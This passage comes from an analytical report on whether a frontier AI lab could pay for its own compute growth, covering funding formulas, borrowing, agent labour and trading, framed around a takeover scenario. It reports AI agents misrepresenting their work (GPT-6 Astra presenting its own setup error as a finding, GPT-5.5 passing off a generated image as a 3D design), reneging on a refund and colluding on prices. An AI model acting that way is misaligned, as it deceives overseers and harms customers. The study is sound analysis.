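Here *k* is the share of revenue that goes to other costs and, on this assumption about timing, *r* is simply the compute return.

Anthropic publishes that ratio as "compute efficiency". It was 2.08 in the second quarter and 1.72 in the third. Sacra notes that the spending counted includes research and training as well as the cost of serving customers. This makes it the right measure here, because a ratio that counted only the cost of serving customers would be much higher and would omit most of the spending. The ratio excludes leases that have not begun.

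If other costs take roughly 30% of revenue, the second-quarter compute return of 2.08 gives 2.08 × 0.7 = 1.46, or growth of 46% a year. The profit margins allow a closer estimate. In the second quarter, compute took 48% of revenue and profit was 19%, so other costs took about 33%, which lowers growth to 40%. The third-quarter figures give 26%. More simply, self-funded growth equals the compute return multiplied by the profit margin, since profit is what remains after the lab has paid for this year's level of compute.

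Buying is slower. Suppose each gigawatt a lab owns brings in revenue *V* a year and costs *P* to build, and a share *d* of the equipment wears out each year. The cash left after other costs buys (1 − *k*) × *V* / *P* new gigawatts for each one the lab already has, and some of them only replace old ones:

growth = (1 − *k*) × *V* / *P* − *d*.

Frontier compute costs about $50 billion per gigawatt. With 80% of that spent on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings that last twenty, 17% of the value wears out each year. Fitzgerald's tally of spending, in which Microsoft said that about two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026 went on short-lived equipment, supports a similar figure of 15%.

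Revenue per gigawatt is the least certain input. If a gigawatt rents for $12 billion a year and each dollar of rent brings in $2.08 of revenue, a gigawatt earns about $25 billion a year. With other costs at 30% of revenue, growth is 0.7 × 25 / 50 − 0.17, or 18% a year. Electricity would lower that by about one percentage point.

| How the lab gets its compute | Self-funded growth a year |
|---|---|
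| Renting, at second-quarter returns | 40% |
| Renting, at third-quarter returns | 26% |
| Buying at $40 billion per gigawatt | 27% |
| Buying at $50 billion per gigawatt | 18% |
| Buying at $60 billion per gigawatt | 12% |

The two methods differ by the money that landlords put up. That money counts as outside investment, so only the lower figures for buying describe a lab that depends on nobody else's money.

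All of these rates are well below the frontier's. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was 4.3 times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier, though higher prices for short-term compute explain some of the increase. It owes at least $70.7 billion for the next 12 months, which is 79% above its third-quarter pace. OpenAI's forecasts imply that its total spending will rise by about 81% in 2027. If 80% a year is the pace to match, a lab that rents compute needs about $2.50 of revenue per dollar of compute. A lab that buys its compute needs about $69 billion a year from each gigawatt, nearly three times the estimate above.

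### Why Anthropic grew faster than the formula allows

Anthropic's record doesn't fit these limits. In the first nine months of 2025, it earned 58 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Under the formula, a lab relying on its own cash must shrink by more than half at that return. But Anthropic spent more than four times as much on compute the next year, and its operating cash flow went from negative to positive.

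Investors paid for the early part of this growth. After that, the compute return rose, to $1.77 per dollar over the first nine months of 2026, because demand for Anthropic's products grew sharply. The formula assumes a fixed return. A lab whose return triples in a year can grow much faster than the table suggests, but it can't count on tripling it again, and Anthropic's return fell in the third quarter.

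OpenAI may now be where Anthropic was a year ago. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were $20.9 billion. If $5 billion of that paid for things other than compute, which is a guess, its compute return was about 0.63. Anthropic's was a little under 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 and had tripled by the following spring. OpenAI would need a similar but smaller improvement to meet its 2027 forecast. That is possible, but both labs are now cutting prices to win customers from each other.

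The assumed delay also matters a great deal. If a lab pays for compute only six months before earning from it, it can go through the cycle twice a year. The second-quarter rate of 40% then becomes 95% a year, enough to keep up with an 80% pace, but the third-quarter rate becomes only 58%, which is too low. The right delay is hard to determine. Compute that answers customers' requests earns money almost at once, and a renting lab pays for it at about the same time. Compute that trains the next model may earn nothing for many months.

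So it is uncertain whether a lab that rents its compute could stay at the frontier on customer income alone, and the answer changes from quarter to quarter. On any of these figures, a lab that had to buy its own data centers would fall behind unless it found a much larger source of income, such as doing profitable work with its own models.

### The same test on the hyperscalers

The hyperscalers are a useful check on the ownership formula because they buy most of their equipment and for years paid for it from their own cash. Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with cash capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using company filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their combined operating cash flow grew about 23% a year, while their capital expenditure grew about 70% a year.

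On those trends, spending catches up with cash around the third quarter of 2026, and combined free cash flow falls to zero. The date is fairly sensitive to the method. Starting the cash flow trend at a different quarter moves it between the second and fourth quarters of the year, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about three months. Oracle had already passed this point, Amazon was about to, and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

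Fitzgerald's figures for the second quarter of 2026 are consistent with this. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months had turned negative. Google's was −$5.9 billion for the quarter, but $53.3 billion over the year. Meta's was $784 million, which was small compared with the $31 billion it had spent on equipment. Microsoft expected its free cash flow to stay positive for its next financial year.

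All five companies are profitable, and their profits are rising. But they can report a profit and run short of cash in the same year, as Larch did when it doubled its compute by buying chips.

If capital expenditure and operating cash flow were equal in the third quarter of 2026, these growth rates imply that spending took only about a third of cash flow in mid-2023. The companies could look self-sufficient for so long because the surplus could absorb three years of 70% growth. Once it is gone, spending funded from cash flow can grow only as fast as cash flow does, which on the recent trend is 23% a year. If spending kept growing at 70%, then one year after the crossing the companies would need savings, loans or new shareholders to cover about 28 cents of every dollar of capital expenditure. Investment may make their cash flow grow faster, but Epoch AI's projection doesn't include a forecast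 of that effect.

This weakens the idea that a lab inside a rich parent company escapes the problem. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, may soon have to borrow to keep expanding at this pace. It can borrow far more easily than a lab can, but if some of the world's most profitable companies can't fund 70% growth from their own cash, a younger company with thinner margins is unlikely to manage it for long.

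### What borrowing changes

A lab can grow faster by borrowing than by spending only its own cash. Suppose it spends $100 on compute and borrows $50 of that for a year at 9% interest. At second-quarter returns, it has $140 left after other costs. It repays $54.50 and keeps $85.50. If it again borrows as much as it puts in, it can spend $171 on compute the next year, which is growth of 71% instead of the 40% it would have managed without borrowing.

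A lab that borrows half of its compute budget grows at twice its self-funded rate, minus the interest rate. At third-quarter returns, it would grow by 43% a year. If its self-funded growth were zero, interest would make it shrink by 9% a year. To grow by 80% a year at third-quarter returns, the lab would have to borrow more than three dollars for each dollar of its own.

The interest rate has a small effect on growth. Raising it from 9% to 13% lowers growth in the first example only from 71% to 67%. A refusal to renew the loan does much more damage. After repaying $54.50, the lab would have $85.50 left and no new loan to match it, so its compute would fall by 15% while its rivals' kept growing. Without the earlier loan, its compute could have grown by 40%. Borrowing to expand therefore gives a lab's lenders more power to stop its growth than they would have had if it had never borrowed.

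Broadcom's $42 billion of notes are an example of such lending. Anthropic can pay its quarterly chip rent with a note instead of cash. According to Rijo, the notes usually carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% on those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

The contract forbids drawing any of the money as cash. A leader could therefore use Broadcom's credit only to keep renting Broadcom's chips, though this could free cash it would otherwise have spent on rent. The notes can also make a lab look more self-sufficient than it is, because rent paid with a note takes no cash out of the company that quarter. Cash flow can stay healthy while the debt builds up.

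Among the other suppliers, Google has set revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity has arrived. The actual targets are redacted in the exhibits filed with the prospectus. A leader planning a takeover could meet such conditions as easily as anyone else, as long as customers kept buying.

OpenAI has fewer ways to borrow because the major rating agencies have not given it a credit rating, a published judgment of how likely a company is to repay its debts. Dina reports that many lenders rely on these ratings and that borrowing without one is expensive. The larger problem is that OpenAI doesn't yet earn back what it spends. Loans can help a lab grow faster if each dollar it spends on compute brings in more than a dollar after other costs. If it brings in less, borrowing only delays the shortfall and adds interest to it.

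That leaves shareholders, who have become harder to persuade. As of early December, OpenAI was still trying to complete a scaled-back round of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had given investors more time to decide. Two of them told the *Financial Times* that the company might have to go public at a lower value unless the mood about AI improved quickly. Investors' doubts were about price and losses, and there was no sign that anyone was worried about a seizure of power. If the round succeeds, it will cover half the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027.

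## Estimating what AI agents could earn by doing paid work

A lab that sells access to its models earns only a small part of what the models' work can be worth. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer might charge $50–100 for an hour of debugging, while GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, could do the same job for $1–10. A lab that did the debugging itself and charged close to the engineer's rate would keep most of the difference.

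Over a year, the lab would earn

income = agents × hours × pay per hour − compute.

An hour here means the work a person does in an hour, since an agent may need only minutes to do it. A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year.

To pay what Anthropic owes for compute over the 12 months from October 2026, AI agents would have to earn about $70 billion. One million full-time workers would bring in that much if each billed $70,000, or $35 an hour. The $70 billion already includes the chips the agents would run on, so their cost shouldn't be subtracted again. A lab would have to build, within a year, a business about the size of Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting and outsourcing companies, which took in about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year with roughly 780,000 employees.

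### Enough chips for millions of workers

In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers". The method compares the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day with the number a person processes in a day. A token is a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of a word.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways, from its hardware and from its usage. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, excluding training and experiments. Those chips can perform around 10²⁵ calculations a day at realistic rates of use. GPT-5 probably needs 100–600 billion calculations per token, which gives 10–100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which is 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter for software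 developers' use gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 19 trillion.

The next step is to estimate how many tokens equal a day's human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may achieve less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks from the evaluator METR that take a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8–8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4–24 million human workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get its median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

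Seven million workers earning $70,000 each would make $490 billion a year, but OpenAI could not necessarily have earned that much from its models. Epoch AI counted only work that the models could already do, and left open how much of it anyone would buy. The chips were also already being used to answer ChatGPT's users, many of whom pay nothing. At GPT-5's list price of $10 per million tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day would have brought in $69 billion a year. OpenAI expects revenue of only $35 billion in 2026, so it doesn't collect even the list price on everything its models write, and human wages are much higher than that price.

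The estimate is more useful for checking whether chips would be the obstacle, and they probably wouldn't be. One million workers is a seventh of the median. The 480,000 H100s would draw about two-thirds of a gigawatt. A lab with five gigawatts could reserve three-quarters of that power for research and still have nearly twice what the H100s need. An older method, which divides a lab's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers, but it relies on a guess about the brain, whereas METR's tasks show what a model actually used.

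### Freelance jobs that AI has attempted

The remaining question is whether a client would pay for what the agents produce. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer was an early attempt to measure this in dollars. In February 2025, it tested models on more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. The best model completed jobs worth about $400,000. SWE-Lancer covered only software, and its result is mostly of historical interest because models have improved so much since.

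The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company, built it from 240 projects that Upwork freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the total price of the projects as $143,991. Half of them cost $200 or less, and they took professionals an average of 28.9 hours. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human reviewers compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

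When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported the score as 16.1% at the time. The leaderboard has no score for the two later versions of Fable, so 15.8% probably understates what the best models can do now.

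Scale Labs defines a measure called "dollars earned" but doesn't list a figure for any model. Multiplying each model's pass rate by the average project price of about $600 gives a rough substitute. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the average is a reasonable guide.

| Model | Projects passed | Pay per project attempted | Most the model could spend per project |
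|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

On these figures, Fable 5 would have earned about $22,700 of the $143,991. It would have made a profit only if it spent less than $95 per project on average. The Center for AI Safety chose spending limits that would let most projects finish, so Fable 5 may have made a small profit. All three models were close enough to breaking even that a modest improvement in quality or price could decide whether they made a profit.

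Wages are also low. Clients paid the human freelancers a little over $20 an hour, and at that rate about 1.7 million people would have to work full-time for a year to earn $70 billion.

These estimates also assume that the lab knows which projects succeeded. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, calibrated it on older models and tested it on two newer ones. The judge passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, compared with 8.3% passed by human reviewers, and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the model had made it with an image generator, and the 3D design it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured block. A reviewer has to open the 3D file to catch that. Paying someone $50 an hour to spend an hour checking each of the 240 projects would cost $12,000, more than half of Fable 5's earnings.

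The test leaves out jobs that involve physical work, talking to clients or results that take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole digital profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

### Work at a research group

Epoch AI has tested models on less tidy tasks, taken from its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

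The leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the tasks' requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was studying so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models.

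*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met its standard for employees. The models tested included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

A model that does poorly overall can still do some tasks well enough that a client would pay for them. Fable 5.1 made Epoch AI's basic charts well enough that the group dropped them from the test and partly automated them. A lab that picked its jobs carefully could start earning long before its models were good at everything. It would probably start with clearly specified code and data analysis, where Hong and colleagues found the models strongest.

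### Shops and a café

In several experiments, AI has run a small business with real money. In Project Vend, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase, in 2025, lost money, partly because Claudius sold tungsten cubes to employees for less than it had paid.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went much better. Claudius had newer models, better tools and a rule to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. But revenue remained tiny. In a message celebrating a day's revenue of $408.75, Claudius's AI manager put the quarter's total at $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and got Claudius out of bad deals.

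Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench. An agent manages a vending machine for a year, negotiating with suppliers and handling late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a later version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition changes how much an agent can earn, so the increase over Opus 4.6 isn't a clean measure of progress.

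In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026)). Early reports put its revenue at only $2,000, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*. Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, thought Luna could do each part of the job but lacked some strategic ability needed to make a profit. The shop was still losing money in September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

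A Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, has not made a profit. It opened with a $21,000 budget and within about a month had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona obtained permits and set up accounts with wholesalers, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and forgot to order bread. Some of the early spending was for setup. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost as much to run as the café took in.

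None of these businesses was compared with a similar one run by people, and many new cafés run by people also lose money. A lab seeking $70 billion wouldn't choose to open cafés either. The trials are more informative about supervision. In every one, people did the physical work, and agents that could handle routine jobs still made odd and expensive mistakes when unsupervised.

### What happens to prices

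The estimates so far depend on the market being large enough for the lab to sell as much work as it likes at today's prices. Clients spent about $4 billion on Upwork in 2024. If a lab cut prices there by 90%, clients would have to buy 175 times as much work for it to earn $70 billion.

Outsourcing is a more realistic target. India exported roughly $225 billion of software and business services in the year to March 2025. Suppose that buyers of this work spend the same total whatever the price, so halving the price doubles the amount they buy. Suppose also that the existing sellers keep all their staff working. To earn $70 billion, the lab would have to do work worth $102 billion at the old prices. This would add 45% to the supply and lower the price by 31%.

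If three labs do the same thing, the price falls by 58% and each lab earns $43 billion. Prices would fall less if existing sellers left the market, and total spending would rise if buyers found many new uses for cheap work. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labor, so the eventual market could be very large, but most of that money pays employees for work that companies don't currently buy from outsiders.

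Competition between labs may matter more than the size of the market. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that the cost of having an AI fill a role will fall to the cost of the compute it uses. Every lab with a good enough model would have the same low costs, and so would clients, who could rent a model and do the work in-house. A lab could then charge $50 an hour for debugging only while nobody else could do it for $10. It would need a model that rivals couldn't match, and it would lose sales by not renting that model to others.

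Some work would also pay too little to be worth doing. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They expect the best models to matter most in a few fields, such as chip design, law, finance and software. Those fields pay far more than $20 an hour, which helps the lab, but their clients are less forgiving of mistakes.

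### Who answers for mistakes

A client who hires a person can withhold payment, demand corrections or sue. An AI agent has no money or professional license to lose, so some company has to take responsibility for its work. If the lab doesn't want to do that under its own name, another firm has to sign the contracts, and a freelance site may check who that firm is.

The experiments give some idea of the legal claims that firm would face. Claudius was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. It also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In the vending simulations, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and several models agreed on prices with their competitors, conduct that could take a real business to court.

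A lab could have people check its agents' work. If every ten hours' worth of output took one hour to check, a lab selling agent work equivalent to that of a million people would need 100,000 reviewers. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the frontier labs at about 10,000 in 2025. The reviewers would cost around 10% of sales if they were paid the hourly rate charged for the agents' work, and more if the work needed senior specialists. Refunds and insurance would add to that cost.

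Customers who buy access to a model decide what it should do, check the result and answer for it to their own clients. Anthropic's sales of $67.8 billion a year therefore already include a great deal of paid work that customers resell to their clients. If Anthropic sold finished work itself, part of the extra revenue would be payment for the tasks its customers now do.

### What else the chips could earn

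The opportunity cost of compute is the value of the best other use of the same chips. Counting it can make a seemingly profitable job unprofitable.

If Fable 5 uses its full allowance on a Remote Labor Index project, it uses tokens that a customer would pay $150 for. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so those tokens would cost the lab about $22. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, a project that brings in $95 on average makes a $73 profit. If a customer is waiting to use them, the lab gives up a $150 sale to earn $95, and is $55 worse off.

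Leading labs rarely have idle chips. Anthropic was already short of them in the third quarter, and running a large business in which agents did paid work would have forced it to rent even more at short-term prices or turn customers away. OpenAI gives many of its tokens to free users, so it could move some chips to paid work without losing much revenue at first, though it would lose future subscribers.

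For the newest models, finished work must sell for a fairly high price to earn a lab more than selling the tokens used to produce it. Fable 5.2 costs customers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). If it writes as much as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, the tokens for an hour's worth of human work would sell for $4–40. If a lab sold the finished work for $35 an hour instead, it would make up to $31 more on the easiest tasks and $5 less on the hardest, before paying anyone to check the result.

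Research is the other large use of compute, and the value lost by taking chips from it is even harder to estimate. Anthropic uses only about a quarter of its compute to serve customers. A lab with a similar split could devote the same amount to paid work by agents if it moved a third of the rest, but it would train its next model more slowly. A leading lab that wants independence from investors so it can stay at the frontier would therefore lose some of its lead.

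### Three estimates

The table combines these deductions for a lab with about five gigawatts of compute. The price per hour is what the lab charges after competition has pushed prices down. The number of workers is based only on output that clients accept. None of these figures comes from a published forecast.

| Per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted work, in full-time workers | 50,000 | 400,000 | 2 million |
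| Hours per worker | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Price per hour | $20 | $30 | $40 |
| Sales ($ billions) | 2 | 24 | 160 |
| Share spent on checking, refunds and insurance | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Cash left to pay for compute ($ billions) | 1.2 | 18 | 144 |
| What customers would pay for the same compute, per hour of accepted work | $15 | $10 | $10 |
| Gain over selling access instead ($ billions) | −0.3 | 10 | 104 |

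The low estimate is close to what the Remote Labor Index supports. In that estimate, the lab wins work worth half of Upwork's yearly total, at freelance wages, and pays people to check all of it. Many attempts fail, which raises the compute used per accepted hour of work. The lab would do slightly better by selling access to its models instead.

The middle estimate requires models to work reliably on clearly specified tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and clients to trust the company selling the work. Sales would be about a third of Accenture's. The $18 billion left for compute would cover a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill for the next 12 months. For a lab that kept its customers, only $10 billion of that would be additional income, because it would otherwise have earned the rest by selling the same compute.

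The high estimate assumes that agents can do most remote work to a professional standard with little checking, and that no rival offers the same work at close to the cost of compute for at least a year. The lab's sales would be $144 billion, more than twice Accenture's. That would pay the $70.7 billion bill twice over, and would still cover the bill if it grew by 80%, to $127 billion. A second year of such growth would raise the bill to $229 billion, which the lab could not cover unless its sales had also grown.

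Current evidence suggests that general freelance work is near the low estimate and software is between the low and middle estimates. But agents may soon have the abilities that the high estimate assumes. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months, and another sixfold rise would bring it to nearly 100%. That would do less to remove the other obstacles, because rival labs would probably be improving at the same time and clients would still want someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

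## Estimating what AI could earn by trading

An AI system that buys shares before they rise makes money without finding a client or guaranteeing its work. But large orders move prices, so the more it buys, the less profit it makes on each dollar invested.

### What the industry earns now

Trading firms measure their income as net trading revenue, which is what their trades make after losses and direct costs but before staff pay and other expenses. Jane Street, a New York firm with 3,500 employees, made a record $39.6 billion in 2025, according to Reuters reporter Sen. Two rivals, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, made about $12.2 billion and $12.3 billion. All three are market makers, which offer to buy and sell throughout the day and keep the small difference between the two prices.

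All three have done better in 2026. Jane Street had made more than $40 billion by the middle of August, even after losing about $15 billion in July (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). If that total is net of the July loss, the firm had made roughly $50–55 billion by the end of June. Citadel Securities passed $15 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (2026, *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元*). Hudson River passed $21 billion over the same period, according to a Bloomberg report linked in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* (Davies, 2026).

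The former trader who expects labs to keep their best models in-house estimates that the most successful trading firms make up to $50 billion a year and the whole industry about $200 billion. Among the specialist firms, only Jane Street comes close to $50 billion, and it may well exceed that in 2026.

The $200 billion estimate is probably too low for 2026 if it includes banks. In 2025, the three market makers made $64 billion, and JPMorgan's $35.8 billion brings the total to $100 billion before counting any other bank or trading firm. Goldman Sachs made $12.0 billion from trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to 卜's *高盛Q2营收创新高*, a Chinese summary of the bank's results. At that rate, it would make $48 billion a year. But $4.5 billion of Goldman's quarterly total came from financing, which includes lending to clients who trade, and a lab couldn't earn that by predicting prices.

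In the first quarter of 2026, Jane Street kept $10.3 billion of its $16.1 billion in revenue as profit, according to the Blockworks newsletter *Trading toward AGI*. At the same 64% margin, a lab would need about $110 billion in trading revenue to pay Anthropic's $70.7 billion compute bill for the next 12 months. That is more than half of the $200 billion and nearly three times Jane Street's 2025 revenue.

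Jane Street's trading revenue includes increases in the value of its shares in private companies. These stakes added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). A lab couldn't spend a gain like that on compute until it sold the shares.

### Why an edge does not scale

A trading edge is the average profit per dollar traded before the trader's own orders move the price. Market impact is the cost of moving it. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, from the finance newsletter Capital Gains, shows how the two are connected. Suppose a clumsy seller is going to push a stock down by 1% over a day. A trader who spots this can buy when the stock is down half a percent and wait for it to recover. But the purchase itself stops the fall, so a bigger purchase leaves less of a recovery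 to profit from.

Researchers have found that impact grows roughly with the square root of an order's size. The cost per dollar traded is about

cost = *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*),

where *Q* is the amount the trader buys or sells in a day, *V* is the value of all trading in that stock in a day, *σ* is the stock's daily volatility (roughly, the size of a typical daily move) and *Y* is a constant near one. Sato and Kanazawa (2025), in *Does the Square-Root Price Impact Law Hold Universally?*, tested the rule on eight years of records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They measured an exponent of about 0.49, where an exact square root would be 0.5.

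A trader with an edge of *a* makes *aQ* before impact, so

daily profit = *aQ* − *YσQ*√(*Q*/*V*).

Profit rises with *Q* at first and later falls. It peaks when an extra dollar of trading adds as much impact cost as it earns, which happens when *a* = 1.5*Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*). Impact then takes two-thirds of the edge and the trader keeps a third. Solving for *Q* gives the best amount to trade,

*Q* = 4*a*²*V* / (9*Y*²*σ*²),

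and multiplying that by *a*/3 gives the most the trader can make:

greatest daily profit = 4*Va*³ / (27*Y*²*σ*²).

If a stock has $1 billion of daily trading and volatility of 2%, and *Y* is 1, a trader with an edge of 0.2% earns the most by trading $4.4 million a day, for a daily profit of about $3,000. Over 500 such stocks and 252 trading days, that comes to about $370 million a year.

These inputs are reasonable for large US companies. An average of 17.4 billion US shares changed hands each day in July 2026, according to *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms. At an average price of $29 a share, that would be about the same as 500 stocks trading $1 billion each. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the US stock market to move, averaged an annualized 17.2% that month, or about 1.1% a day. Single stocks usually move more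 than the market.

Doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight, because the trader makes twice as much profit per dollar traded and can trade four times as many dollars. The table shows this for the same 500 stocks. Its second column roughly indicates how hard each edge would be to achieve, assuming every stock rises or falls by exactly 2% each day.

| Edge | How often the trader must predict the direction correctly | Best amount to trade per stock per day | Profit per year |
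|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52.5% | $1.1 million | $47 million |
| 0.2% | 55% | $4.4 million | $370 million |
| 0.4% | 60% | $18 million | $3 billion |
| 0.8% | 70% | $71 million | $24 billion |
| 1.15% | 79% | $147 million | $71 billion |

To pay Anthropic's compute bill by trading, a lab would have to trade 500 stocks every day for a year and be correct roughly 79% of the time. It would also account for about 15% of the trading in each stock, and traders that large have to file reports with regulators.

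Having more money to trade with doesn't help. In the example with the 0.2% edge, a trader who put $10 million a day into each stock instead of $4.4 million would make nothing, because impact would use up the whole edge. Anthropic's roughly $250 billion in cash wouldn't raise its trading profits unless its predictions also improved.

### Where the formula stops being reliable

The $370 million estimate leaves out several costs. The formula counts impact only once, but a trader who buys a stock usually has to sell it later. If selling costs as much as buying, profit falls to a quarter, about $93 million. Fees also reduce profit disproportionately, because they lower the edge before it is cubed. Fees of 0.05% would cut an edge of 0.2% to 0.15% and the profit to $157 million.

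The formula also treats the 500 stocks as unrelated. Shares in similar companies tend to move together, so a large order for one chipmaker's stock can raise the price of another chipmaker's stock that the trader wants to buy next.

The formula gives absurd results for very large edges. In February 2026, IBM's shares plunged after Anthropic hinted that it was interested in rewriting old programs in COBOL, a language that many businesses still run on IBM machines. A lab knows about its own announcements before anyone else does. If it knew that one would make the example stock fall by 10%, the formula would put the optimal sale at 11 times the stock's daily trading volume.

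A more realistic plan would be to sell 10% of the daily volume for ten days before the announcement. That would build a $1 billion bet and make about $80 million after accounting for the sales' own effect on the price. A lab would need a dozen such announcements a year to earn $1 billion, and regulators might well treat the trades as insider dealing.

In other ways, the formula underestimates earnings. It covers one prediction a day on US stocks and leaves out bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign markets. It also doesn't describe market makers, who mostly earn money from people in a hurry to trade instead of paying to trade quickly themselves. This is one reason Jane Street can make a hundred times the $370 million.

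But market making is the part of the business that large language models are least suited to do directly. Some of Jane Street's strategies require a computer to respond in less than 100 nanoseconds, according to Ron Minsky, the firm's co-head of technology, quoted in the newsletter Blockworks. Blockworks estimates that an advanced language model might be a million times slower. Marc Khoury of Hudson River says language models are good at predicting prices one minute ahead, but too slow to make money from it. A lab could have its AI write fast trading programs instead, but the established firms can use AI for that too.

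A lab that traded on slower predictions would be more like a quantitative hedge fund, which uses statistical models to choose its investments. According to Davies, such funds did very badly in 2026, while market makers broke records. Prices moved up and down a great deal without a clear trend, which suits market makers because they trade with people in a hurry to buy or sell.

### How AI models have traded so far

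The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, a contest that the start-up Nof1 held in October and November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies for about two and a half weeks. The models received prices and other market data but no news, and could trade with borrowed money.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Together, the six models turned $60,000 into about $43,000.

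The ranking is probably weak evidence of which model trades best. Each model had only one account, and the six coins tend to rise and fall together, so each account amounted to a few large bets. The size of the losses is more informative, because a careful trader doesn't lose half of an account in under three weeks. In a later round on US stocks, only an unreleased version of Grok made money overall, gaining about 12%. Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the contest can't show how well a lab could trade today.

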